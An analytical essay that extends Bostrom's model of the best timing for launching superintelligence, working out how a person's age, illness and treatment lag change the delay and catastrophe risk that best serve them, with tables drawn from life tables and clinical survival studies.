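# How Age and Health Change the AI Delay That Best Serves a Living Person

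## The question and the ideas it rests on

Superintelligence is a hypothetical kind of AI that would outperform people at practically every intellectual task. Writers on the subject say it might kill everyone alive if nobody can control it, or cure most diseases, including ageing, if it works as its makers intend. If both outcomes are possible, the date it arrives matters to every living person. Delay would allow more safety research, which would make the system less dangerous, but some people would die before it could help them. An 85-year-old cannot wait as long as a 15-year-old, so the best date for one may be a bad date for the other.

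*Possible Divergence in AGI Risk Tolerance between Selfish and Altruistic agents*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site about how to do the most good), reduces the problem to one choice made by a 55-year-old. Humanity could switch on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any intellectual work that a person can, today with a 50% risk of extinction or in 70 years with a 1% risk. The writer assumes that an AGI that spared humanity would probably cure ageing too.

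A 55-year-old would be 125 by the later date, so for that person the safe option amounts to no AGI. They would live out an ordinary lifespan, another 15 to 50 years by the writer's estimate. The risky option gives even odds of dying now or living for millennia. If the ordinary remainder averages 28 years, an illustrative figure, the risky option gives more expected years whenever life after a success would average more than 56 years. The writer has thousands in mind, so a selfish 55-year-old might well take the risk.

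Counting future generations changes the calculation. Waiting cuts the risk of extinction by 49 percentage points, and extinction would prevent all future lives, which the writer numbers in the quadrillions. A seventy-year delay is trivial by comparison, and on this view the writer finds the coin flip "abhorrent". One commenter disputes the labels and thinks the real split is between longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, and everyone else. That seems right, because a person can be perfectly unselfish and still care only about people who are already alive.

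### The patient and the surgeon

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays in technology can be worth it if they lower the risk of extinction. He was counting all possible future people. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) leaves them out and looks for the timing that would suit people who exist now.

This is the person-affecting view: it counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever anyone chooses. It is wider than narrow self-interest, which covers one person's own future years and how good they are. A grandmother of 85 acting on narrow self-interest would want superintelligence soon. On the person-affecting view she would also have to weigh her granddaughter's sixty or seventy expected years, and those of strangers. In most of his models Bostrom gives the whole world population a single average number of years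 left, so the answer for humanity is also the selfish answer for one average person. The two come apart once people differ in age. (Several readers think self-interest is the wrong basis for the decision altogether, which is a separate dispute.)

Bostrom argues against people who liken building superintelligence to Russian roulette, and against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban. He replies that everyone also dies if nobody builds it, at a current rate of 170,000 people a day. He instead compares the choice to that of a patient with advanced coronary artery disease who is considering a bypass. Without the operation, the patient might expect to live several more months, with a small but growing chance each day of a fatal cardiac event. The operation carries a much higher immediate risk of death, but if it succeeds, the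 patient gains many years in better health. Whether and when to operate depends on factors such as the patient's appetite for risk and the chance that a more skilful surgeon will become available later.

The comparison with an operation works well for one person's odds but less well for consent. In a comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, one reader pointed out that a failed operation kills only the patient, while a failed superintelligence would also kill everyone else now living and prevent future generations from existing. Replying to a related complaint, Bostrom argued that one can work out the tradeoffs of a choice without settling who ought to make it. That defence is fair but limited, and it means that the calculations below don't establish anyone's right to act on them.

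Bostrom says that the analysis in his paper does not, on its own, support any particular policy. Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, nevertheless summed up the paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, under a heading that ends "so we should go for it".

*Launch* is the moment someone deploys superintelligent AI at scale. Bostrom concedes that there may instead be a long series of partial deployments, but treats launch as a single event to keep the structure clear. *Delay* is the time until launch, counted either from now or from when launch becomes possible. *Catastrophe risk* is the probability that a launch at a given time kills everyone. Bostrom notes that it could equally stand for the expected share of humanity killed by a launch. The danger is the same for a person who has no idea whether they would be among those killed.

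The patient's underlying disease corresponds to a person's *death rate*, which is their yearly risk of dying from causes other than AI (the technical literature calls this the "hazard"). Their *remaining life expectancy* is the average number of years that a person of their age and health has left without superintelligence. If a death rate never changed, remaining life expectancy would be one divided by that rate, so a steady 2.5% a year would mean 40 years. This formula doesn't hold for real people because their death rates rise with age.

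### Whether a launch would cure ageing

All of this rests on the assumption that a successful launch brings medicine that can stop or reverse ageing. Without it, the 55-year-old's coin flip looks foolish. *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence*, a link post on LessWrong, identifies the same premise, that a well-behaved superintelligence could deliver biological immortality quickly, and accepts it as fact. Bostrom is only a little more guarded. He expects cures for all diseases and therapies that restore the old to "full youthful vigor", citing a book on nanomedicine, his own earlier book and an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. These are projections, and nobody has reversed ageing in a person.

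The best-known sceptic about very long lives is Jay Olshansky, a professor of public health at the University of Illinois in Chicago. He told TIME that earlier gains in life expectancy came from things like clean water, sanitation, vaccines and better surgery, and that these have nearly reached their limit. His team later published "Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century" in *Nature Aging*. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, an article on an advocacy site, describes the stir the paper caused among longevity enthusiasts.

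According to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*, Olshansky's team thinks further radical life extension in long-lived countries "remains implausible" unless new technologies address ageing itself. A researcher interviewed for Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits for now* accepts that past data show a limit to how far present medicine can lower mortality, but adds that such data cannot show whether that limit will hold. The Fight Aging! blog post *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century* goes further and calls it foolish to bet against therapies aimed at the causes of ageing, while admitting that none is yet in widespread clinical use.

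The demographers and Bostrom do not really contradict each other. Olshansky's evidence is about what happens without a technology that acts on ageing, and Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would supply one. If anything, the demographic work supports the other half of his comparison, since it suggests that ordinary medicine will not save the people who wait. The claim that superintelligence would save them remains a conjecture, which the demographic work does not support. A reader who doubts it can include that doubt in the calculation as a number.

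### Launch now or never

Bostrom's first model allows two options, launching today and never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left, which is global life expectancy at birth (roughly 73) minus the median age (a little over 30), rounded. This estimate is slightly low because a 30-year-old has already survived the risk of dying in childhood, but the difference hardly matters here. After a successful launch, everyone permanently has the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. That rate is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years (1/0.0007).

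If x is the catastrophe risk, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. For the general case Bostrom writes m₀ and m₁ for the death rates before and after launch, and q₀ and q₁ for the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching then wins when

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

The threshold would rise from 97.1% to 98.6% if life after launch were twice as good as life now, and to 99.7% if it were ten times as good.

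Readers on LessWrong attacked the 97% threshold, and some called the 1,400 years arbitrary. Bostrom agreed in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he had picked the number "somewhat arbitrarily", to show that life expectancy can rise even at high levels of risk. He also denied that the model shows a 97% risk to be acceptable, because it ignores who gains and who loses and values a person's thousandth year of life as much as their next one. His table is nevertheless headed "Acceptable AI-risk". The model also leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI, which another commenter thought quite likely.

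Bostrom works out the threshold only for an average person. Putting other remaining life expectancies into his inequality shows how the threshold changes with age. A remaining life expectancy of five years is roughly right for someone in their late eighties or a younger person with a grave illness, and 60 years for someone of about 20 in a rich country. The inputs are illustrative, and a year of life counts the same before and after launch.

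| Years left without superintelligence | Threshold if success means 1,400 years | Threshold if success adds 100 years | Threshold if success adds 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.6% | 95.2% | 80% |
| 20 | 98.6% | 83.3% | 50% |
| 40 | 97.1% | 71.4% | 33.3% |
| 60 | 95.7% | 62.5% | 25% |

If success would bring 1,400 years of life, age makes little difference to the choice, because the possible gain far exceeds what either a young or an old person could lose. A 20-year-old needs at least a 4.3% chance of success to accept the risk, about twelve times the 0.36% that an 88-year-old needs, but both would accept any catastrophe risk below 95%.

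The results differ in the last column, which assumes a 20-year gain for the average person. Bostrom includes it as the case in which medicine improves but ageing itself stays unsolved. A person with five years left would have five times as long to live, so a catastrophe risk of up to 80% is worth taking. Someone with 60 years left would gain only a third more and should refuse any risk above 25%. At a risk of 50%, the older person should therefore favour launching and the younger one should oppose it. How far old and young disagree about launching at all depends on how much life the launch would add.

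Doubt about the medicine has a similar effect. If someone gives it a one in ten chance of working, and expects an ordinary remaining lifespan if the launch is safe but the medicine fails, their threshold is still 96.5% with five years left but drops to 69% with 60 years left. The calculation is the same for someone who thinks the medicine will exist but gives themselves a one in ten chance of getting it. One LessWrong reader imagined that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires would get it, and put the new average life expectancy at 40.00005 years. The figure should be nearer 40.0005, but either way the average doesn't measure the prospects of a person who is not a billionaire.

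### From whether to when

The launch-now-or-never model cannot be used to work out how long anyone should wait, because waiting is not one of its options. The choice from the Effective Altruism Forum is between launching today, with a 50% risk of catastrophe, and launching in 70 years. That risk is far below every threshold in the 1,400-year column, so under the model people of all ages should want to launch today. But the model assumes that the alternative is never launching. A 70-year wait amounts to that for the 55-year-old, but a child of ten could live to see the launch.

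Suppose the child has a 60% chance of living to 80, and that the medicine would work as well on an 80-year-old as on anyone else. Launching today gives the child 0.5 × 1,400, or 700 expected years. Waiting gives 0.6 × 0.99 × 1,400, or about 830, plus the decades lived in the meantime. Both the child and the 55-year-old expect 1,400 years from a success, but the child does better to wait and the 55-year-old does better to launch, because the child is more likely to be alive when the safer system arrives.

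Bostrom says that, other things equal, the old and the sick should want an earlier launch than the young and healthy, but he gives no figures by age. Calculating them requires a model in which the catastrophe risk falls each year while people continue to die, and his timing formula is based on that tradeoff.

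## How a person's risk of dying sets their best delay

Bostrom models this tradeoff for one average person. With death rates that rise with age, the same model also gives the best delay for young and old people.

### The timing model

Bostrom lets the catastrophe risk start at p₀ and fall by the same fraction every year. That fraction is the *rate of safety progress*. At 10% a year, a risk of 50% becomes 45% after one year, 40.5% after two and about 17% after ten. For the algebra he converts the yearly fraction g into a continuous rate, r = −ln(1 − g), so 10% a year becomes r = 0.105. The catastrophe risk after a delay of t years is then

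P(t) = p₀ × e^(−rt)

As before, m₀ and m₁ are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch. For Bostrom's average person, they are 2.5% and about 0.07%, which correspond to remaining life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years.

A person who waits t years has two stretches of life to add up. One is the wait itself, which they may not survive. The other begins at launch and lasts 1/m₁ years on average, but only if the person is still alive and the launch goes well. Since e^(−m₀t) is the chance of surviving the wait, the expected remaining years are

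E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P(t)) / m₁

The *best delay* is the t that makes this sum largest. Calculus gives the exact answer, but the example of a single extra year shows the logic. Suppose the risk from AI is 50% today and safety progress is 10% a year. Another year of research cuts that risk by five percentage points, which is worth 70 expected years (5% of 1,400). The person also has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year. Dying would lose them a 50% chance of 1,400 years, so the expected loss is 17.5 years. This is less than the 70 years gained, so waiting is better.

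It doesn't stay that way. Each further year of research removes less risk, because less is left to remove, and dying costs more, because the launch that the dead person misses would have been safer. In symbols, waiting a little longer pays as long as

r × P + m₁ > m₀ × (1 − P)

On the left is the risk that research removes, plus a small term for the time lived during the wait. On the right is the chance of dying multiplied by the chance that a launch would have gone well. Rearranging gives the point at which waiting stops paying:

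P ≤ (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

The right-hand side is the person's *tolerable risk*, the catastrophe risk at or below which they do better by launching than by waiting longer. For the average person with 10% yearly progress it is 18.6%. The best delay is the time that the risk takes to fall from p₀ to that level:

best delay = (1/r) × ln[ p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the risk is already tolerable and the best delay is zero. With a starting risk of 50%, the formula gives a delay of 9.4 years.

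Waiting that long raises the average person's expected remaining life from 700 years to about 910. Their chance of being alive after a successful launch rises from 50% to 64%, although about one in five people like them would die during the wait. Changing the delay by a few years makes little difference. A delay of either 5 or 15 years would still give about 875 expected years, within 4% of the best result.

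### Why both fast and slow safety research favour an early launch

Bostrom works out the best delay for seven starting risks and seven rates of safety progress. A selection from his table follows.

| Safety progress per year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
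| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 99% | 6 months | 10 months | 12 months | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

(One entry in the full table looks like a slip. For 1% progress and a 95% starting risk Bostrom prints 14.3 years, the same as for 80%, but his formula gives about 31.)

In the column for a 50% risk, the delay is zero when research makes no progress, rises to several years as research speeds up, and then shrinks to months. Faster research lowers the risk a person should tolerate, because each further year of waiting reduces the risk by more. The average person should accept a risk of 69% when progress is 1% a year, 18.6% at 10% a year and 3.4% at 50% a year. But faster research also reaches any given level of risk sooner. When progress is very slow, a 50% risk is tolerable because waiting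 for a much lower one would take longer than most people have left. When progress is very fast, people should wait for a low risk, but the wait is only a year or two.

The best delay is therefore longest at intermediate rates of progress. With a 50% starting risk, immediate launch is best if progress is below about 2.3% a year. The best delay peaks at 9.6 years when progress is between 7% and 8% a year, then falls as progress gets faster.

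The corner is marked "never launch" because, with a 99% risk that research cannot reduce, launching gives an average of 14 years (1% of 1,400), and the person already has 40. As r shrinks towards zero, the tolerable risk rises to 97.1%, the earlier threshold for launching now or never. That threshold is therefore the special case in which nobody expects safety research to make progress.

Bostrom cites an earlier version of this rule, from a minimal model that Binder published in 2021. In that model, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of improvement in safety equals the rate of background danger. "Safety" must mean the chance that a launch goes well. If the catastrophe risk falls from 20% to 18% in a year, the risk has shrunk by a tenth, but the chance of a good launch has grown from 80% to 82%, a proportional gain of only 2.5%. That gain equals the yearly death rate of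 Bostrom's average person, who should then be nearly indifferent about waiting. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economics paper on regulating the pace of AI, treats Binder's and Bostrom's rules as the same condition, a balance of "safety versus exposure".

They differ in whose danger they count. In Binder's model, the background danger is the risk that something other than AI wipes out humanity. If that risk were 0.1% a year, an illustrative figure, and safety progress cut the risk from AI by 10% a year, the tolerable AI risk would be about 0.9%, and getting there from 50% would take 38 years. An individual's yearly risk of dying is far higher than humanity's risk of extinction, so an individual has much more reason to hurry.

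### Years left as a first guide

Bostrom's formula represents the person's own prospects with a single number, m₀. Changing m₀ shows roughly how the best delay varies with remaining life expectancy. The figures below count every year of life equally and use illustrative values of 50% for the starting risk and 10% a year for safety progress.

| Years left without superintelligence | Death rate per year | Tolerable risk | Best delay |
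|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.7% | 13% | 12.7 years |
| 40 | 2.5% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 20 | 5% | 32% | 4.3 years |
| 10 | 10% | 48% | 0.3 years |
| 5 | 20% | 65% | None |

On these inputs, the best delay is zero for anyone with less than roughly nine years left to live. It gets longer as remaining years increase, as one would expect, but surprisingly slowly. Someone with 60 years left would wait only 12.7 years, barely three more than someone with 40. That seems too short for a healthy 20-year-old, and the problem is a flaw in the model.

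The formula assumes that a person's risk of dying is the same every year. At a constant rate that leaves people 60 years on average, 1.7% die in the first year and 15% in the first ten. Real 20-year-olds die far less often than that, and most of their deaths come half a century or more later. In *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026), an American's risk of dying within the year is 0.127% at age 30 and doesn't reach 2.5%, the rate Bostrom gives his average person, until age 74. The constant-rate model therefore overstates young people's risk of dying soon and sets their best delay too short.

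### The rule when death rates rise with age

Dropping the assumption takes little extra mathematics. Let h be the person's death rate at the moment in question, which rises as they grow older, and let S(t) be their chance of surviving t years. The expected remaining years are again the time lived before launch plus S(t) × (1 − P(t)) / m₁. Waiting a little longer still removes catastrophe risk at the rate r × P and still exposes the person to death, now at the rate h. The launch rule therefore keeps its form, with h in place of m₀:

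launch once P ≤ (h − m₁) / (h + r)

A person's later death rates don't affect the choice between launching today and launching next month, because a successful launch on either date would replace them all with m₁. The only downside of a short extra wait is the chance of dying during it.

Future death rates still matter when choosing the launch date in advance. As the years pass, the risk of catastrophe falls, while the risk the person can tolerate rises with their death rate. The best date to launch is when the two risks are equal, which happens only once.

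Remaining life expectancy is a poor guide to a young person's current risk of dying because it averages over their whole future, and far more 30-year-olds will die at 80 than at 35. When death rates rise with age, one divided by remaining life expectancy overstates the current death rate at every age. For example, a 70-year-old American has 16 years left on average, which suggests a death rate of about 6% a year, but the actual rate is under 2%.

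### An example mortality schedule

Adult death rates rise roughly exponentially with age, a regularity known as the Gompertz law. A simple schedule of this kind has a death rate of 2% a year at age 70 that doubles every eight years:

h = 2% × 2^((age − 70)/8)

The official life table by Arias and colleagues covers the whole US population in 2024. The schedule is close to this table over most of adult life.

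| Age | Schedule: yearly death rate | US 2024: risk of dying within the year | Schedule: years left | US 2024: years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.06% | 0.13% | 50.7 | 50.3 |
| 50 | 0.35% | 0.39% | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| 70 | 2.0% | 1.8% | 16.1 | 16.0 |
| 80 | 4.8% | 4.6% | 10.1 | 9.4 |
| 90 | 11.3% | 13.8% | 5.7 | 4.6 |

The schedule fits worst at the two ends of the age range. At 30 its death rate is only half the real one, because it leaves out most of the accidents and other external causes that account for most deaths in early adulthood. At 90 it overestimates remaining life expectancy by about a year.

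Both columns are also limited because official tables of this type apply the death rates of 2024 to every later year of a person's life. Someone who is 30 now will be 80 in the 2070s, and medicine may have changed by then.

### Best delays by age

Putting the schedule into the launch rule gives the delays below, with safety progress at 10% a year throughout. The last column shows the delays that the constant-rate formula would give the same people based on their remaining life expectancy alone.

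| Age now | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 50%, from years left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 13.5 years | 19.7 years | 24 years | 26.5 years | 11.3 years |
| 50 | 3.2 years | 10.2 years | 15 years | 17.5 years | 7.6 years |
| 70 | None | 1.5 years | 6.7 years | 9.4 years | 2.9 years |
| 80 | None | None | 3 years | 6 years | 0.4 years |
| 90 | None | None | None | 3 years | None |

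A 50-year-old who faces a 50% risk of catastrophe has such a low death rate today that they should tolerate a risk of only 2.6%. Fifteen years later, at 65, their death rate has risen to 1.3% and their tolerable risk to just over 10%, and research has by then lowered the actual risk to the same level. An 80-year-old's tolerable risk starts at 31% and rises quickly, matching the falling catastrophe risk after three years, at about 36%. A 90-year-old's tolerable risk is already 51%, so the initial 50% risk is acceptable immediately.

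These thresholds are far below those for choosing between launching now and never launching, which were all above 95% when success meant 1,400 years of life. Older people in particular appear willing to accept much less risk when they can wait a few years for a better option.

In the 50% column, each additional year of age shortens the best delay by four to six months. A person ten years younger than another would therefore want to launch about four or five years later, and would be five or six years younger at their best launch date than the other person would be at theirs. The 30-year-old would be 54 at launch and the 70-year-old nearly 77. The constant-rate formula gives delays less than half as long at 30 and 70, and hardly any delay at 80.

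If the starting risk is 5%, everyone over about 57 should launch immediately, but the 30-year-old should wait more than 13 years, until the risk is down to 1.2%. Lowering the starting risk moves the dividing line towards younger ages, but the generations still disagree about when to launch.

Replacing the simplified schedule of death rates with actual US rates hardly changes the pattern across ages. No delay in the 50% column changes by more than eight months. At a 5% starting risk, the 30-year-old's delay drops from 13.5 to about 11.5 years, because people in their thirties and forties die more often than the schedule assumes.

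The rule gives anyone under about 31 a tolerable risk below zero, because their death rate on the schedule is lower than the one Bostrom assumes after a successful launch. In the US table, a ten-year-old has about a 0.01% chance of dying within the year, a seventh of the post-launch rate. The rule therefore implies that even a perfectly safe launch today would put the child in more danger, but only because it assumes that everyone would then have the mortality of a healthy 20-year-old. The sensible reading is that a healthy child has almost nothing to gain from an early launch. On the schedule, a ten-year-old facing a 50% starting risk would do best to wait about 34 years.

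The Effective Altruism Forum post offers two options: launch today at a 50% risk, or in 70 years at 1%. The rule gives both the 55-year-old and the ten-year-old a better delay than either. If the risk fell at a constant percentage rate between those two points, safety progress would be 5.4% a year. The 55-year-old would then do best to wait about 14 years, until age 69, when the risk would be 23%, and the ten-year-old would do best to wait about 41 years.

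### What a wrong date costs

The best delay alone doesn't show how much a person loses when someone else sets the launch date. Life after a successful launch is so long in this model that a person's outcome depends mostly on whether they live to see one. The next table gives their chance of doing so for a 50% starting risk, 10% yearly progress and the example schedule.

| Age now | Launch now | After 3 years | After 7 years | After 15 years | After 24 years |
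|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 63% | 76% | 88% | 91% |
| 50 | 50% | 63% | 74% | 80% | 72% |
| 70 | 50% | 59% | 63% | 48% | 19% |
| 80 | 50% | 54% | 48% | 21% | 2% |
| 90 | 50% | 43% | 26% | 3% | Almost none |

Young people lose little if the launch comes somewhat early. A 15-year delay instead of a 24-year one lowers a 30-year-old's chance by three percentage points. For an 80-year-old, a 15-year delay instead of a three-year one lowers the chance from 54% to 21%. An immediate launch, however, lowers the 30-year-old's chance by 41 points compared with their best date, and the 80-year-old's by only four.

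### What else moves the dates

Everything so far depends on the rate of safety progress, but Gan points out that no one has measured how much protection a month of safety research brings. Gan instead fits a model to the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, about the last stretch of development. This stretch runs from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed, it takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A 12-month pause at its start, with the usual share of computing power going to safety, lowers that chance to 40%.

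A drop from 75% to 40% means a year of waiting removed nearly half of the risk. Gan calculates that if developers also gave safety research the computing power that normally goes into making AI more capable, the remaining risk would be 15%, four fifths less than the original 75%. These numbers come from one group's opinions, and Gan spreads the danger over many months instead of putting it all in one launch. Still, the reductions are much closer to Bostrom's row for 50% yearly progress than to the 10% used above.

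The best delay varies less with age when safety research progresses faster. If research removed half of the remaining risk every year, the best delays from a 50% starting risk would be about 9 years at age 30, 6 at 50, 3.7 at 70, 2.7 at 80 and 1.7 at 90. The gap between the youngest and the oldest would shrink from 24 years to about seven, and even the 90-year-old would now do best with a short delay. Slower progress widens the gap. If research removed only 1% of the remaining risk a year, the best delay would be 28 years at age 30 and 11 at 50, while people of 70 and over would do best with an immediate launch. Bostrom's table gives "launch now" for the same inputs, which is right for the old but far too early for the young.

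The rule can mislead if the rate of progress changes. It compares today's death rate with today's rate of research progress, so it can favour launching just before research speeds up. Bostrom expects such a burst once developers have the finished system to study. If research removed risk at a rate of 90% a year for some months, a 90-year-old's tolerable risk during those months would be about 5%, so someone who had been ready to accept a 50% risk would have good reason to wait.

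Waiting may also be dangerous for reasons unrelated to age. Gan separates the hazard of moving to a stronger AI from the hazard of living alongside the existing one. In Gan's 18-month scenario, with the usual share of computing power spent on safety, a pause that starts after about month 16 makes catastrophe more likely, because the existing system is by then so dangerous and little development remains for new knowledge to make safer. Bostrom likewise thinks that if near-AGI systems change death rates quickly, they are more likely to raise them than lower them, for instance through new bioweapons or war.

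A danger that everyone faces during the wait adds the same amount to each person's death rate. It shortens the best delay most for the young, because their death rate was so low to begin with. Suppose that each year of waiting carries an extra 1% risk of death, which a successful launch would end. With a 50% starting risk and 10% yearly progress, the best delay falls from 24 years to about 15 for the 30-year-old, but only from 3 years to 2.4 for the 80-year-old. People who expect the wait itself to be dangerous should therefore see less conflict between the interests of old and young.

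The number of years of life that success would bring affects the best delay less than it affected the choice between AI now and never. If success brought 140 years of life instead of 1,400, the best delay would lengthen from 24 to 31 years at age 30 and from 3 to just under 4 years at age 80. The delay stays short for an 80-year-old because they are unlikely to survive a long one.

Age affects the best delay only through the risk of dying, which can differ a good deal between people of the same age. Arias and colleagues put the yearly risk of dying at 50 at 0.49% for American men and 0.29% for women. A man of 50 has about the same risk as a woman of 56. If a man and a woman are both 50, and they face a 50% starting risk from AI with 10% yearly progress in reducing it, his best launch date comes about two years before hers.

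## Illness, the wait for treatment and medical progress without superintelligence

A diagnosis can change a person's death rate far more than sex does. Serious illness can give a 50-year-old the death rate of someone in their late seventies, which brings the 50-year-old's best launch date forward by years. But a launch can save patients only if the treatment reaches them, and people with very little time left may not live long enough to get it.

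### Death rates after a diagnosis

Heart failure, in which the heart cannot pump enough blood for the body's needs, shows the effect at many ages. *Trends in survival after a diagnosis of heart failure* (Taylor, Ordóñez-Mena and colleagues, 2019) followed 55,959 people in the UK aged 45 or older who were diagnosed between 2000 and 2017. About 76% were alive after one year, 46% after five and 25% after ten.

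The table shows the best delays implied by their survival rates, again assuming a 50% starting risk and safety progress of 10% a year. The last column gives the delay for an ordinary person in the middle of each age band, based on the example schedule of death rates.

| Age at diagnosis | Alive after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Best delay with heart failure | Best delay, ordinary person |
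|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45–54 | 90% | 79% | 65% | 6 years | 15 years |
| 55–64 | 88% | 71% | 53% | 3.7 years | 10.7 years |
| 65–74 | 84% | 59% | 35% | None | 6.7 years |
| 75–84 | 77% | 43% | 18% | None | 3 years |

In the youngest group, heart failure shortens the best delay from 15 years to about six. After the first year, about 3.5% of these patients die annually, a rate that ordinary Americans don't reach until their late seventies. For the second group, waiting 3.7 years gives less than 1% more expected life than launching immediately.

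Ageing makes each year more dangerous than the last, but heart failure is most dangerous just after diagnosis. In the first year, 16.5% of patients aged 65 to 74 died, compared with about 8% in each of the next four years. At a 50% risk from AI, a newly diagnosed 70-year-old should therefore want an immediate launch, while one who had already survived a year with the disease would do slightly better to wait about a year.

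These results depend on which patients the researchers count. *Survival of patients with chronic heart failure in the community* (Jones, Roalfe and colleagues, 2019) pooled 60 studies and found that 86.5% of patients were alive after one year and 56.7% after five, well above the UK figures. The studies covered chronic or stable heart failure outside hospital, which probably leaves out many early deaths.

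Severity matters too. *Epidemiology of heart failure in Germany* reports deaths over two years by New York Heart Association class, which runs from I (no limits on ordinary activity) to IV (symptoms even at rest). The next table compares classes I and IV with two other groups of patients. The first is 201 people with dementia who had just entered a nursing home, studied by Krier, Le Goff and colleagues (2024) in *Mortality in Newly Admitted Nursing Home Older Adults with Dementia in France*. The second, from *Temporal Trends in Pancreatic Cancer in New South Wales, Australia*, is people whose cancer had already spread to other organs.

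| Group | Published figure | Death rate per year | Tolerable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure, class I | 14.6% dead within 2 years | 0.08 | 42% |
| Dementia, entering a nursing home | Half dead within 39 months | 0.21 | 67% |
| Heart failure, class IV | 53.3% dead within 2 years | 0.38 | 78% |
| Metastatic pancreatic cancer | 81.2% dead within 1 year | 1.67 | 94% |

The death rates are based on a constant danger of dying. They are continuous rates, so they can exceed 1. At a rate of 1.67 a year, the average patient would live about seven months. If the starting risk is 50%, only the first group should want a delay, and it should last about a year and a half.

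When someone is frail enough, age is a poor predictor of how long they have left. *Change over time in characteristics and survival of residents*, an analysis of insurance claims for 113,829 new nursing home residents in Germany, found that 35.5% of those aged 65 to 74 died within a year, compared with 33.3% of those aged 75 to 84.

The death rate may understate a dementia patient's reasons for wanting an early launch. Bostrom imagines superintelligent medicine curing Alzheimer's disease by regrowing the lost neurons, but new neurons would not necessarily bring back the memories that the old ones held. If they didn't, the patient's real deadline would be the point at which too little of the person was left to restore, which could come years before death.

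### Disability without a shorter life

Bostrom lists the sick alongside the poor and the miserable as people who should prefer an earlier launch. Illness can give someone two reasons for this. It can shorten their life, and it can make their present life worse, which leaves them with less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds.

The second reason has little effect on the best delay. Suppose a 50-year-old has gone blind but has a normal death rate for their age. If they care equally about all future years, even an unlimited improvement in their quality of life would shorten their best delay by only about four months, from 15 years to 14.7. The same improvement would shorten a 30-year-old's best delay by about a year.

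A blind person may have a great deal to gain from a successful launch, but they lose most of that gain if the launch kills them, and they will very probably still be alive in ten years, when a launch is more likely to succeed. Their disability matters more if the choice is between launching now and never launching, or if they are impatient for relief. A 50-year-old with heart failure may feel better from day to day than someone with severe chronic pain and still have much more reason to hurry.

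### When treatment arrives after the launch

In Bostrom's models, everyone's death rate falls on the day of a successful launch. Real patients would have to wait for researchers to develop, test, manufacture and deliver a treatment. The *treatment lag* is the time between a successful launch and the day a given patient receives life-extending treatment. Patients would face the danger of the launch immediately but would benefit only if they lived until their treatment arrived.

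Suppose that the lag is L years and that the patient's death rate, h, stays the same until treatment. A successful launch then gives them an average of V more years:

V = (1 − e^(−hL)) / h + e^(−hL) / m₁

The first part is the time they can expect to live during the lag. The second is their chance of surviving the lag multiplied by the 1,400 years that follow. Putting V into the launch rule gives their tolerable risk:

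P ≤ (h − 1/V) / (h + r)

With no lag, V is 1/m₁ and the formula reduces to the earlier one. The table shows the tolerable risk for different patients when safety progress is 10% a year.

| Average years left | No lag | 5-year lag | 10-year lag | 20-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 32% | 32% | 31% | 31% |
| 10 | 48% | 48% | 48% | 46% |
| 5 | 65% | 65% | 64% | 55% |
| 2 | 82% | 81% | 68% | 3% |
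| 1 | 90% | 82% | 5% | Almost 0 |
| 0.5 | 95% | 11% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

If treatment followed launch without a lag, sicker patients should accept more risk. With a ten-year lag, tolerable risk peaks at about 72% for someone with two and a half years left, then falls sharply for people with less time. Someone with one year left has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving ten years, so a launch offers them almost no benefit and might kill them sooner. At a 50% risk, launching today would cut their expected remaining life from a year to about six months. A purely selfish patient in this position has no use for a safer launch later either, and would prefer that nobody launched while they were alive.

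With a five-year lag, the same patient's tolerable risk is 82%. This figure is questionable because the patient has only a 1 in 150 chance of living to receive the treatment, and the calculation multiplies that chance by the 1,400 years treatment would bring. If treatment brought 100 years instead, the tolerable risk would be 36%.

Assuming a constant death rate can also badly understate a patient's chance of surviving the lag. Of the patients in New South Wales diagnosed in 2009 with metastatic pancreatic cancer, 13% were alive after one year, 4.3% after three and 3.7% after five. If the death rate had stayed at its first-year level, only about 1 in 27,000 would have lived five years. The actual figure was 1 in 27, because patients who survived the first years were much less likely to die in the years that followed.

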